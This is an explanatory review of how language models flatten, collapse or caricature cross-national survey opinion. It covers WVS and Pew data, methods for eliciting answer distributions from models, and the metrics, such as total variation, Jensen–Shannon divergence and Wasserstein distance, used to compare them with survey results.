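# How Language Models Flatten and Caricature National Opinion

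## What a country's opinion looks like in survey data

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which also lets it answer questions. Researchers give such models questions from opinion surveys, often with an instruction to answer as someone from a particular country would, and compare the output with what people in that country told interviewers. Some want to know whose views a model reproduces, while others hope a model could stand in for respondents who are slow and expensive to reach. A survey shows how answers are distributed within a country, never a single national opinion, and both kinds of research repeatedly find the same faults in how models reproduce that distribution. The model gives a country's most common answer and loses the disagreement around it, or it makes countries look more alike, or less alike,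 than they are.

One survey question asks people whether they personally believe that sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Russia 42.1 per cent of respondents called it acceptable and about 31 per cent unacceptable. The remaining 27 per cent or so gave some other answer, such as that it depends on the situation. The question is one of many cross-national questions in the paper's dataset, GlobalOpinionQA. A national opinion distribution is the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer to a question. The modal answer is the one that the largest share chose, here "morally acceptable".

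Among Russians in the survey, the most common answer was that sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, but 58 per cent did not give that answer. Fewer than a third chose "morally unacceptable", close to the share of Americans who did (about 31 per cent). A newspaper headline saying that Russians accept such sex, or that they disapprove of it, would be wrong about most of the Russians surveyed and would leave out this similarity with Americans.

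### Two cross-national surveys

Durmus and colleagues took their questions from two survey programmes that much of this research relies on. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys, which cover politics, media, technology, religion, race and ethnicity. The World Values Survey (WVS) is an academic project that studies beliefs and values and how they change. According to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, the WVS has recorded the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981.

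Both programmes offer respondents a fixed list of answers, though the scales vary. A Pew question on whether men make better business executives than women offers two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and "don't know". A WVS question on whether employers should put people of the country before immigrants when jobs are scarce adds a middle option, "neither agree nor disagree". A person with no firm view can choose the middle option on the WVS question, but on the Pew question has to lean one way or say "don't know". The distribution of answers therefore depends partly on the options offered, as well as on what people think.

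The World Values Survey defines a country's population as everyone aged 18 or over who has lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. "Turkish opinion" in these data therefore means the opinion of people who live in Turkey, including foreign residents but not emigrants. According to WVS Indonesia, interviewers mostly visit people at home and record their answers on paper or on a computer.

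For its seventh wave, the World Values Survey set an effective sample size of 1,200 in countries of more than two million people and 1,000 in smaller ones. The effective size is the number of people a simple random sample would need for the same precision. The actual number tends to be higher because interviewers often work through clusters of neighbouring households. With an effective sample of 1,200, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200)), so a model whose figure differs from the survey's by a point or two may not be wrong.

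No sample matches its country's population exactly, so survey teams weight the answers. If women make up 60 per cent of the people interviewed but only half of the adult population, the team counts each woman's answer as 0.83 of an answer (50/60) and each man's as 1.25 (50/40). If 40 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men agree with a statement, weighting raises the overall share who agree from 48 to 50 per cent. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the WVS team in South Africa weighted its sample to the full population and interviewed roughly three times as many people as teams elsewhere, because of the country's diversity. Weighting corrects the sample only on traits that the team has recorded, so it cannot help if the women who answer the door think differently from those who do not.

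The share of respondents in country *c* who chose answer *o* is *n*(*o*, *c*) / *n*(*c*), where *n*(*o*, *c*) is the number who chose *o* and *n*(*c*) is the number who answered the question. If the responses are weighted, sums of the respondents' weights replace the two counts.

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which Durmus and colleagues used, ran from 2017 to 2022. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories for that wave. Its final update, in April 2024, included interviews from India conducted in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* gives January 2024 as the start of the eighth wave, which was planned to run until 2026. A researcher who compares a model released in 2026 with the seventh wave is mostly comparing it with people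 who answered four to nine years earlier, so part of any mismatch may come from changes in opinion since then.

### Centre, disagreement and distance

Three quantities in survey data are easy to confuse: where a country's answers centre, how much its people disagree with one another, and how much countries differ. The invented figures below show each quantity separately for two countries that answer the question on jobs and immigrants. The mean is the average of the answers, scored from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"), and the standard deviation measures how widely the answers scatter around it.

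| | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 2.45 | 1.32 |
| Country B | 10% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 3.55 | 1.32 |

The average answer in Country A is on the agreeing side of the scale and the average in Country B is on the disagreeing side, 1.10 points apart. This difference is large enough that a journalist could fairly write that the two countries see the matter differently. But opinion varies equally within each country, and the two populations overlap a good deal. If we pick one person from each country at random, they give the same answer about 17 per cent of the time, and the person from A is more opposed to the statement another 20 per cent of the time.

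Statisticians compare disagreement within countries with the differences between them by splitting the variance, the square of the standard deviation, into two parts. When the countries count equally, the total variance is the average variance within countries plus the variance of the country means. Here that is 1.75 + 0.30 = 2.05, so about 15 per cent of the variation is between the two countries and 85 per cent is within them.

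Real questions with very large national gaps give similar results. Durmus and colleagues report the shares of people who would choose a strong economy over a good democracy: 83.08 per cent in Russia, 48.67 per cent in Turkey and 41.2 per cent in the United States. Russia and the United States are 42 points apart. Yet if we sort the answers into "a strong economy" and everything else, and weight the two countries equally, the difference between them accounts for only 19 per cent of the variance.

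### How much of the variation lies inside countries

Cross-cultural psychologists and management researchers have estimated this split for values in general. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's four value dimensions: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, preference for competition over care, and discomfort with uncertainty. When they sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions, about 16 to 21 per cent of the variance lay between these groups and the rest within them. On acceptance of unequal power, seven broad occupations separated the samples better than the 32 countries and regions did.

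The data points in that analysis are sample averages, not individuals. Averaging cancels out most of the disagreement within a sample, so the share of variation that lies within countries should be higher still among individuals. Earlier estimates from individual answers agree. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own estimate that country explains 4.2 per cent of the variance in survey responses, and a reanalysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang (2005) that put the figure at 1 to 7 per cent. These numbers are low partly because chance affects a single answer a good deal, through a misread question or a passing mood, and all of that counts as variation within the country. Comparisons between models and surveys also use single questions, so the lower range is arguably the better guide to them, though some questions, such as the one on democracy and the economy, fall far outside it.

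In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz analysed three datasets that used different measures of values, including World Values Survey samples of 84,887 respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere ranked values tied to autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values appeared to be shared within countries but to differ between them. A small share of variation between countries therefore does not mean that people within each country disagree about everything. On some questions there is little disagreement anywhere, and a model that gives nearly unanimous answers to those is not flattening opinion.

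All of this work concerns values that people state in a questionnaire. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, instead examined which chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers used the polling company YouGov to recruit 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), in samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as a request for travel tips or for help with a difficult conversation, and chose among four replies. For most prompts, the researchers selected one reply at each end of a value dimension and one in between, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived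 from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. A participant's score on a dimension was the average position of the replies they chose.

In all five countries, scores peaked near the balanced middle, with a substantial share of people in every quadrant. The two dimensions explained no variation between countries, although Inglehart and Welzel had found that they separate countries well. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the original questions asked about God, abortion and national pride, whereas their own prompts asked for productivity tips and wedding toasts. If they are right, how much countries should differ depends on the topic, and a simulation has to be checked against survey figures for each one.

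This study probably somewhat overstates the spread of opinion within countries. The main analysis leaves out the default reply, which participants picked 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned the two dimensions. If these were split evenly, an American's score on one dimension rests on about three choices, so few that chance alone would scatter the scores. When the researchers put the default replies back in, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a considerable part of each population still fell on the survival side.

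### Three distortions

A simulated country is the set of answers a model gives when it is supposed to speak for that country's people. The model can get the centre of opinion right but the amount of disagreement wrong, or the reverse. *Within-country collapse* is the loss of disagreement inside one simulated country. *Between-country flattening* means that simulated countries differ from one another less than the real ones do. *Caricature* means that they differ more than the real ones do, or that the model overstates a group's typical traits. The next table applies each distortion to Country A. Country B is the mirror image in every row, so its standard deviation is the same.

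| | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Mean of A | Mean of B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 2.45 | 3.55 | 1.32 |
| Within-country collapse | 0% | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 2.45 | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| Between-country flattening | 17% | 26% | 20% | 23% | 14% | 2.91 | 3.09 | 1.31 |
| Caricature | 55% | 20% | 5% | 12% | 8% | 1.98 | 4.02 | 1.34 |

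Checking only the national means would miss the collapsed version, in which the strong opinions on both sides have vanished, while checking only the standard deviations would miss the other two. The distortions can also occur together. If a model answered "agree strongly" every time for Country A and "disagree strongly" every time for Country B, it would produce both within-country collapse and caricature.

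Some papers use "flattening" for the loss of disagreement inside a group, which others call consensus collapse, and some use it for the loss of difference between groups. Two papers that both report flattening may therefore have measured different things. Below, "between-country flattening" refers to the loss of differences among countries, and "collapse" refers to the loss of disagreement inside one.

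The source of a distortion depends partly on how developers build the model, which they do in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The second, post-training, turns the base model into a usable assistant by tuning it on instructions, people's preferences among replies, and rewards. Durmus and colleagues tested a model that had been through both stages, with human feedback that came mainly from North Americans. They point out that models tuned on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question than base models do. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the cause may therefore be the tuning more than a failure to learn about a country from text.

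## How an opinion distribution is drawn out of a model

A survey team counts the answers of a thousand or more people, but a language model is a single program, so researchers first have to decide what to count. They use four elicitation methods to obtain a distribution of answers from a model. The same model can look divided under one method and nearly unanimous under another.

A question from GlobalOpinionQA will serve as the example. It asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, with "depends on the situation" as a fourth option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, give the survey shares for three countries:

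| | A. Acceptable | B. Unacceptable | C. Not a moral issue | D. Depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 39% | 9% | 47% | 5% |
| Japan | 67% | 6% | 25% | 2% |
| Pakistan | 1% | 95% | 2% | 2% |

Suppose a researcher wants a model to reproduce the British row.

### Four ways to question a model

One method uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher writes out the question and the lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Suppose the prompt also tells the model to answer as a British respondent, and the four probabilities are 0.18, 0.01, 0.76 and 0.01. The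 remaining 0.04 belongs to other tokens, such as "The". Dividing each of the four by their sum, 0.96, gives a distribution of 19, 1, 79 and 1 per cent.

This spread measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, not the share of people who hold each opinion. The model might give "C" a probability of 0.79 because most Britons choose it, but it might also do so if all Britons gave the same answer and the training text left some doubt about which one.

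Letter probabilities take little compute to obtain, because one pass through the model gives the whole distribution. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used them in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* to simulate 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. They worked from the 20 most likely tokens, so they had to approximate the probability of any answer letter outside that list. Some commercial services do not release the probabilities.

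Repeated sampling needs only the model's answers. The researcher sends the same prompt, say, 100 times and counts the letters that come back. The answers vary because the software draws at random among the likely tokens. If the model replies with a single letter and the software leaves the probabilities unaltered, the counts approach the same 19, 1, 79 and 1 per cent, so sampling only adds noise to the letter probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at zero practically all 100 answers would be "C". The two methods can differ if the model writes out its reasoning first, since the reasoning in each run may lead to a different letter.

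Repeated draws from a model sometimes hardly vary. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that concerned travel instead of opinion. When asked 300 times to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis, the model gave only 2 different airports. When asked once for a whole distribution, it listed 35.

Other researchers describe a different person in each prompt, take one answer per prompt, and pool the answers as a pollster would. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, did this with profiles of real World Values Survey respondents that listed age group, sex, education, urban or rural home, and country. The spread of answers then comes mostly from differences between the profiles. For 9 per cent of the simulated Britons to call drinking unacceptable, roughly 9 per cent of their profiles have to lead the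 model to that answer. But real people with the same profile disagree. On alcohol, this is perhaps because of religion, which these profiles left out. If the model always gives the same answer for the same profile, the pooled answers omit that disagreement, and opinion seems to depend more on demographic traits than it does.

The last method is to ask the model to state the percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asks for a list that pairs each answer letter with a probability, so the reply for Britain might be A 40, B 10, C 45 and D 5 per cent. The model is estimating how a population answers, as a well-read foreigner might. For countries, however, the prompt requests the distribution of answers from, for example, "a typical respondent from Mongolia". A typical respondent, strictly speaking, gives one answer, so it is unclear whether the percentages describe one person's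 uncertainty or disagreement within the country.

Some studies combine methods. In one variant in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), every simulated respondent states percentages and the researchers average them. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses a prompt that requests the same kind of answer from GPT-5-mini. The researchers also instruct the model not to assume that a person always answers the same way and to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 in most cases, so part of the spread comes from their instructions.

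### Stating a distribution and producing answers that follow it

Meister and colleagues compared methods on the same questions. They used 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries differ strongly, 100 contentious questions from Pew surveys of Americans, and a new set of ratings in which 346 people said how likely they were to read each of a selection of 235 books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats or the people of a country. In half the conditions, it also included five other questions with that group's real answers. The five models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and have all since been superseded.

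The researchers obtained each distribution from letter probabilities, from stated percentages, and from a variant of repeated sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a row (ABBBAAB and so on). They first tested all three methods with a prompt that told the model how often a coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability of the token for heads was often far from the figure in the prompt, while the stated percentage and the sequence of 30 flips came much closer. Lopsided letter probabilities are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks information about a population.

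For the survey questions, the measure of error was total variation, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. These are the average errors on the cross-national questions:

| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.241 | 0.301 | – |
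| GPT-4 | 0.279 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.455 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.293 | 0.351 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.356 | 0.399 | 0.442 |

Giving every option an equal share gives an error of 0.486, so GPT-4's letter probabilities were no better than guessing without reading the question, while its stated percentages were much better. Across all three sets of questions, its letter probabilities had a higher error (0.550) than equal shares (0.363).

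Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It is the percentage by which a model's error grows when it has to produce individual answers instead of stating percentages. Across all three sets, the gap ran from 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 44 per cent for Claude Opus. A small gap doesn't mean a model is accurate. GPT-3.5 stated the least accurate percentages of the five models, so its error had less room to grow. The gap may also be somewhat inflated, because even thirty random draws from the true survey distribution would miss it by 0.092 on average on the cross-national questions, while stated percentages have no sampling error.

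Crowd workers also guessed how each group had answered the American questions and rated the books. Their average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Meister and colleagues do not find GPT-4's smaller error very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of their political opponents' views, and few social scientists would accept such guesses in place of a survey.

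Newer models show much the same pattern. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B the same profiles twice, once asking for a single answer and once asking for percentages. They scored the pooled results for 63 countries by Jensen–Shannon divergence, on which 0 is a match and 1 is the greatest possible difference. Single answers scored between 0.27 and 0.38, and percentages between 0.037 and 0.046. Because the countries are pooled, these scores do not measure how well the models did for any one country. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, returned unusable output for 85 per cent of the requests for percentages on these questions.

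*BehaviorBench* (2026) compares two methods on nine tasks: asking a model to state the distribution and pooling its individual answers. Stated distributions tend to be more accurate, except among models trained on data about human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on pooled answers and last on stated distributions.

Liu and colleagues measured how evenly answers were spread using normalised entropy, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when every option has an equal share. On the World Values Survey questions, real countries averaged 0.77. The letter probabilities of three openly available models averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, which is far too concentrated. Their stated percentages averaged between 0.83 and 0.87, which is a little too even. The stated percentages are better because their spread is closer to that of real countries, since the two methods did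 about equally well when the researchers compared only the model's top answer with the country's most common answer.

When the prompt named a country, the two methods also produced different top answers on 37 per cent of the questions, averaged over the three models. A model might give "not a moral issue" as the most common British view of drinking, then choose "morally acceptable" when told to answer as a Briton. A good score for stated percentages therefore does not show how the model would behave in a simulation where it answers as one person after another.

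### Answer order and labels

Another weakness of letter probabilities is that they depend on which answer carries which letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models released between 2019 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions are about facts such as sex, health insurance and income. The reference data cover about 3.2 million people.

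A model might give "A" a probability of 0.8 whichever answer it stands for. The model would then seem to represent a population that is 80 per cent male when "male" is listed first, and 80 per cent female when "female" is. The researchers measured this tendency, which they call A-bias, by averaging the probability of "A" over the possible orders of the answers and subtracting the probability an unbiased model would give it. In this example, the A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Every model tested had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in the small models, and post-training did not remove it.

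Averaging each *answer's* probability over all the orders cancels the effect, leaving 50 per cent for each sex in the example. The real base models' averaged distributions were also close to equal shares on every question, both where the population splits almost evenly, such as sex, and where nearly everyone gives the same answer, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. Averaging also removed most of the differences between base models. The distributions from models with post-training varied more from question to question but were still closer to equal shares than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

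This is compatible with the finding that letter probabilities are too concentrated. In the example, the model's probabilities are lopsided under any single order but even out when averaged across orders.

A model can appear to share a country's opinions when it has only spread its probability evenly across the answers. If a model gives each of the four answers on alcohol 25 per cent, its total variation from the survey is 0.36 for Britain, 0.42 for Japan and 0.70 for Pakistan. Britain would rank as the most similar, and the model would seem to have British views on drinking, because British opinion is the most divided of the three.

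Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups whose answers were most evenly split among the options looked best represented by almost every model they tested. This pattern held among American states, among 60 demographic groups in Pew's American surveys, and in the cross-national data that Durmus and colleagues used. An earlier study had reported that base models are most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Those groups also had the most evenly split answers to that study's questions. Three of the larger post-trained models did not follow the pattern on those questions before the correction for order, so evenness does not explain every ranking.

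The census prompts described no person and named no country, so there was little reason to expect the models to answer like the American population. The criticism therefore applies most directly to studies of the opinions a model expresses by default, but it also applies to stated percentages. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country. The model's training text contains virtually no Mongolian, yet Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and territories in similarity to its output. Mongolian answers in the World Values Survey are spread almost evenly over the options. The researchers do not rule out that the model's output really is closer to Mongolian opinion, but we cannot tell from the score.

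### Asking for the percentages directly

Two recent studies centre on percentages that the model states directly. The first, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), uses 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. It divides the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, giving 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, GPT-4o-mini answered the question 20 times as a member of the group, with a short justification each time. In separate requests, it stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

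The stated percentages were closer to the survey in 77 per cent of the combinations, mainly because their spread was closer to that of the real respondents. The standard deviation of the 20 individual answers was on average 0.42 too low, largely because all 20 answers were often the same. The standard deviation of the stated percentages was only 0.04 too high. Repeated answers sometimes did better where the real group was nearly unanimous. On alcohol in Pakistan, for instance, a model that answered "morally unacceptable" all 20 times would be wrong about only 5 per cent of people.

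The errors in the stated percentages were also easier to predict. A statistical model that used only the wording of the question, the group and the type of prompt explained about 53 per cent of the variation in error on questions it had not seen. For the repeated answers, the same approach did worse than assuming the average error every time. A pollster could use these predictions to decide which questions still need human respondents. But Gong and colleagues tested only one language model, and its training data run to October 2023, seven months after the survey results came out. They consider it unlikely that the model had seen tables for these groups but cannot rule it out.

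The other study, *大規模言語モデルと世界各国の価値観とのアライメント* (roughly, "Alignment between large language models and the values of the world's countries"), covers 66 countries and territories. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) published it without peer review. They obtained percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions from GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls the further answers would have to move along the scale. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86, which on a question with four options means moving answers by about 0.4 of a step on average. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States and Chile (both about 0.90) and was furthest from Egypt and Myanmar (both about 0.79). Mongolia was again among the best matches. The researchers suggested that the model had learned about Mongolia indirectly, from text that connects regional media and languages, but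 the country's even spread of answers is a simpler explanation.

They then tested ten countries in eight languages: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay in Spanish, and China, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Russia, Vietnam and Brazil in their main languages. For each country and model they compared four prompts: plain English, English with an instruction to answer as someone from the country, English with that instruction and some real survey distributions, and the national language. Prompting in the national language gave the best match in 31 of the 40 cases. GPT-5's score for Vietnam, for example, rose from 0.81 with the plain English prompt to 0.87 in Vietnamese. An English-language version of the study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), tests more models and reports that the national language helped in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons.

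### What to check before comparing two papers

Durmus and colleagues had also translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people in the corresponding countries. In the newer study, all four models did better in both Russian and Chinese than in plain English. Better multilingual training may be the reason. But Durmus and colleagues read letter probabilities from a single model, while the newer study used stated percentages, so the change of method could account for some or all of the difference. Separating the two explanations would require applying both methods to the same models.

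Papers about lost disagreement are even harder to compare without this information. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the three question sets in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. The average normalised entropy was 0.32 for letter probabilities, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.75 for the human answers. A paper using letter probabilities could therefore fairly report that these models understate disagreement, while one using stated percentages could report that they exaggerate it.

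Two papers that use the same method can get different results because of details in their procedures. A prompt that includes a country's real answers to similar questions gives the model an advantage over one that only names the country. When a paper uses letter probabilities, readers need to know whether the researchers varied the order of the options. With any method, readers need to know how many replies the researchers discarded and whether the model read the scale in the right direction. The number of answers also matters. With 20 answers per question, a share can be measured only in steps of 5 percentage points, and an opinion held by 2 per cent of a country will usually not appear.

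## How the gap between two distributions is measured

Researchers compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution from the survey. Several formulas measure the gap between the two, and they can rank the same models differently. In the invented example below, people in one country answer a question scored from 1 ("agree strongly") to 4 ("disagree strongly"), and three models simulate their answers.

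| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | 2.55 | 0.86 |
| Unanimous model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Displaced model | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 3.40 | 0.66 |
| Even model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.50 | 1.12 |

The unanimous model always gives the country's most common answer. The displaced model keeps most of the country's disagreement but shifts its answers too far towards "disagree strongly". The even model would return the same shares for any country.

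### Distances that ignore the order of the answers

Total variation, the measure that Meister and colleagues used, is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of respondents who chose answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of the model's answers that were *i*. For the displaced model this gives ½ × (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.35) = 0.40, so 40 per cent of its answers would have to change to match the respondents' distribution. The figure is 0.60 for the unanimous model and 0.25 for the even one.

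The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ) / 2:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

Comparing each distribution with the midpoint avoids two problems with an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions directly. That measure becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose, as the unanimous model does three times. Its value also depends on which distribution comes first. According to *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), swapping them could reverse a conclusion about whether a model represents human opinion.

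The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random samples, uses natural logarithms, which make the maximum about 0.69. Many papers instead report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. The even model has a divergence of 0.05 and a distance of 0.23, so a reader who mistakes the distance for the divergence would overestimate its gap from the survey more than fourfold.

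Even measures that ignore the order of the answers can disagree. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with people who had answered a survey on security. The models looked close to the respondents by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most were far off by a chi-square measure. Chi-square divides each squared error by the share of people who gave that answer, so errors on rare answers weigh heavily. If a model overstates an answer by 4 percentage points, the error counts 40 times as much when 1 per cent of people gave that answer as when 40 per cent did. The models in this study put too much probability on rare answers.

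### A distance that counts steps

Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both models, although the first is nearly right. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this example to explain their choice of the Wasserstein distance (W1), which also accounts for how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They used it to compare nine early models with 60 demographic groups in Pew's American surveys.

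W1 is easiest to calculate from cumulative shares. If *P*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose answer *k* or a lower one, and *Q*ₖ is the same share for the model, then on a scale with *N* answers

W1 = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

In the example, the cumulative shares are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.85 in the survey and 0, 0.10 and 0.50 for the displaced model. The gaps of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.35 add up to a W1 of 0.85, so answers have to move an average of 0.85 of a step. W1 is 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.75 for the unanimous model and 0.15 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.25 for the even one.

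Total variation ranks the displaced model ahead of the unanimous one, and W1 reverses their order. More of the unanimous model's answers are wrong, but most of the wrong ones are off by only one step.

Santurkar and colleagues turned W1 into an alignment score, which several later papers adopted. It is the average over all questions of

1 − W1 / (*N* − 1)

The divisor is the greatest W1 possible on the scale. The unanimous model scores 0.75, the displaced model 0.72 and the even model 0.92. These scores look high partly because a score of 0 is rarely possible. A model can score 0 on a question only if all the respondents chose the same end of the scale. The worst possible model for this survey would always answer "agree strongly" and still score 0.48. The average of 0.86 that GPT-5 reached on World Values Survey questions is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

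W1 also requires a number for every answer. Scoring the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 treats the step from "agree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "agree strongly" to "agree", and few respondents would accept that. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution in interpreting W1 for this reason. Answers that don't fit the order need a separate rule. Santurkar and colleagues left out refusals, and when the last option was a hedge such as "neither", they gave it the mean score of the other options.

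Some questions have answers with no natural order, such as "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" and "not a moral issue". Total variation or a Jensen–Shannon measure suits these questions better. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training, using W1 for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. She divided each distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1. Both scores therefore run from 0 to 1, but they are not interchangeable. The even model would get 0.92 with W1 and 0.77 with the Jensen–Shannon distance.

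### Measuring disagreement on its own

Normalised entropy, which Liu and colleagues used to compare elicitation methods, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*

An answer that nobody chose adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0.90 for the survey in the example, 0 for the unanimous model, 0.68 for the displaced one and 1 for the even one. Entropy ignores the order of the answers, which matters a lot when measuring disagreement. A country split equally between "agree strongly" and "agree" has the same entropy (0.5) as one split equally between "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly".

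*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a measure that is easier to picture, the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same (Σ *p*ᵢ²). In the example, this is 0.315 for the survey and 1 for the unanimous model. Dividing the model's figure by the survey's gives the collision ratio, here 3.2. A ratio of 2 means the model in effect uses half as many different answers as people do. This ratio, too, ignores order. The researchers tested four small models on questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Before further training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

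Dispersion retention does take order into account. It is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers:

σ_r = σ(model) / σ(human)

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports σ_r alongside W1 for 12 countries and six World Values Survey questions. A σ_r of 0.5 means that a model keeps half the standard deviation and therefore a quarter of the variance.

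Like the standard deviation, σ_r does not measure where the answers are centred. If a model answered for the first section's Country A with Country B's distribution, σ_r would be exactly 1, although W1 would be 1.10. The ratio is also unstable when nearly all respondents agree. If 2 per cent of respondents and 8 per cent of a model's answers are one step away from an otherwise unanimous view, σ_r is 1.9, which looks like a serious exaggeration, while W1 is only 0.06.

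These are the results for the three models:

| | TV | JSD | W1 | Entropy (survey: 0.90) | σ_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaced model | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Even model | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.29 |

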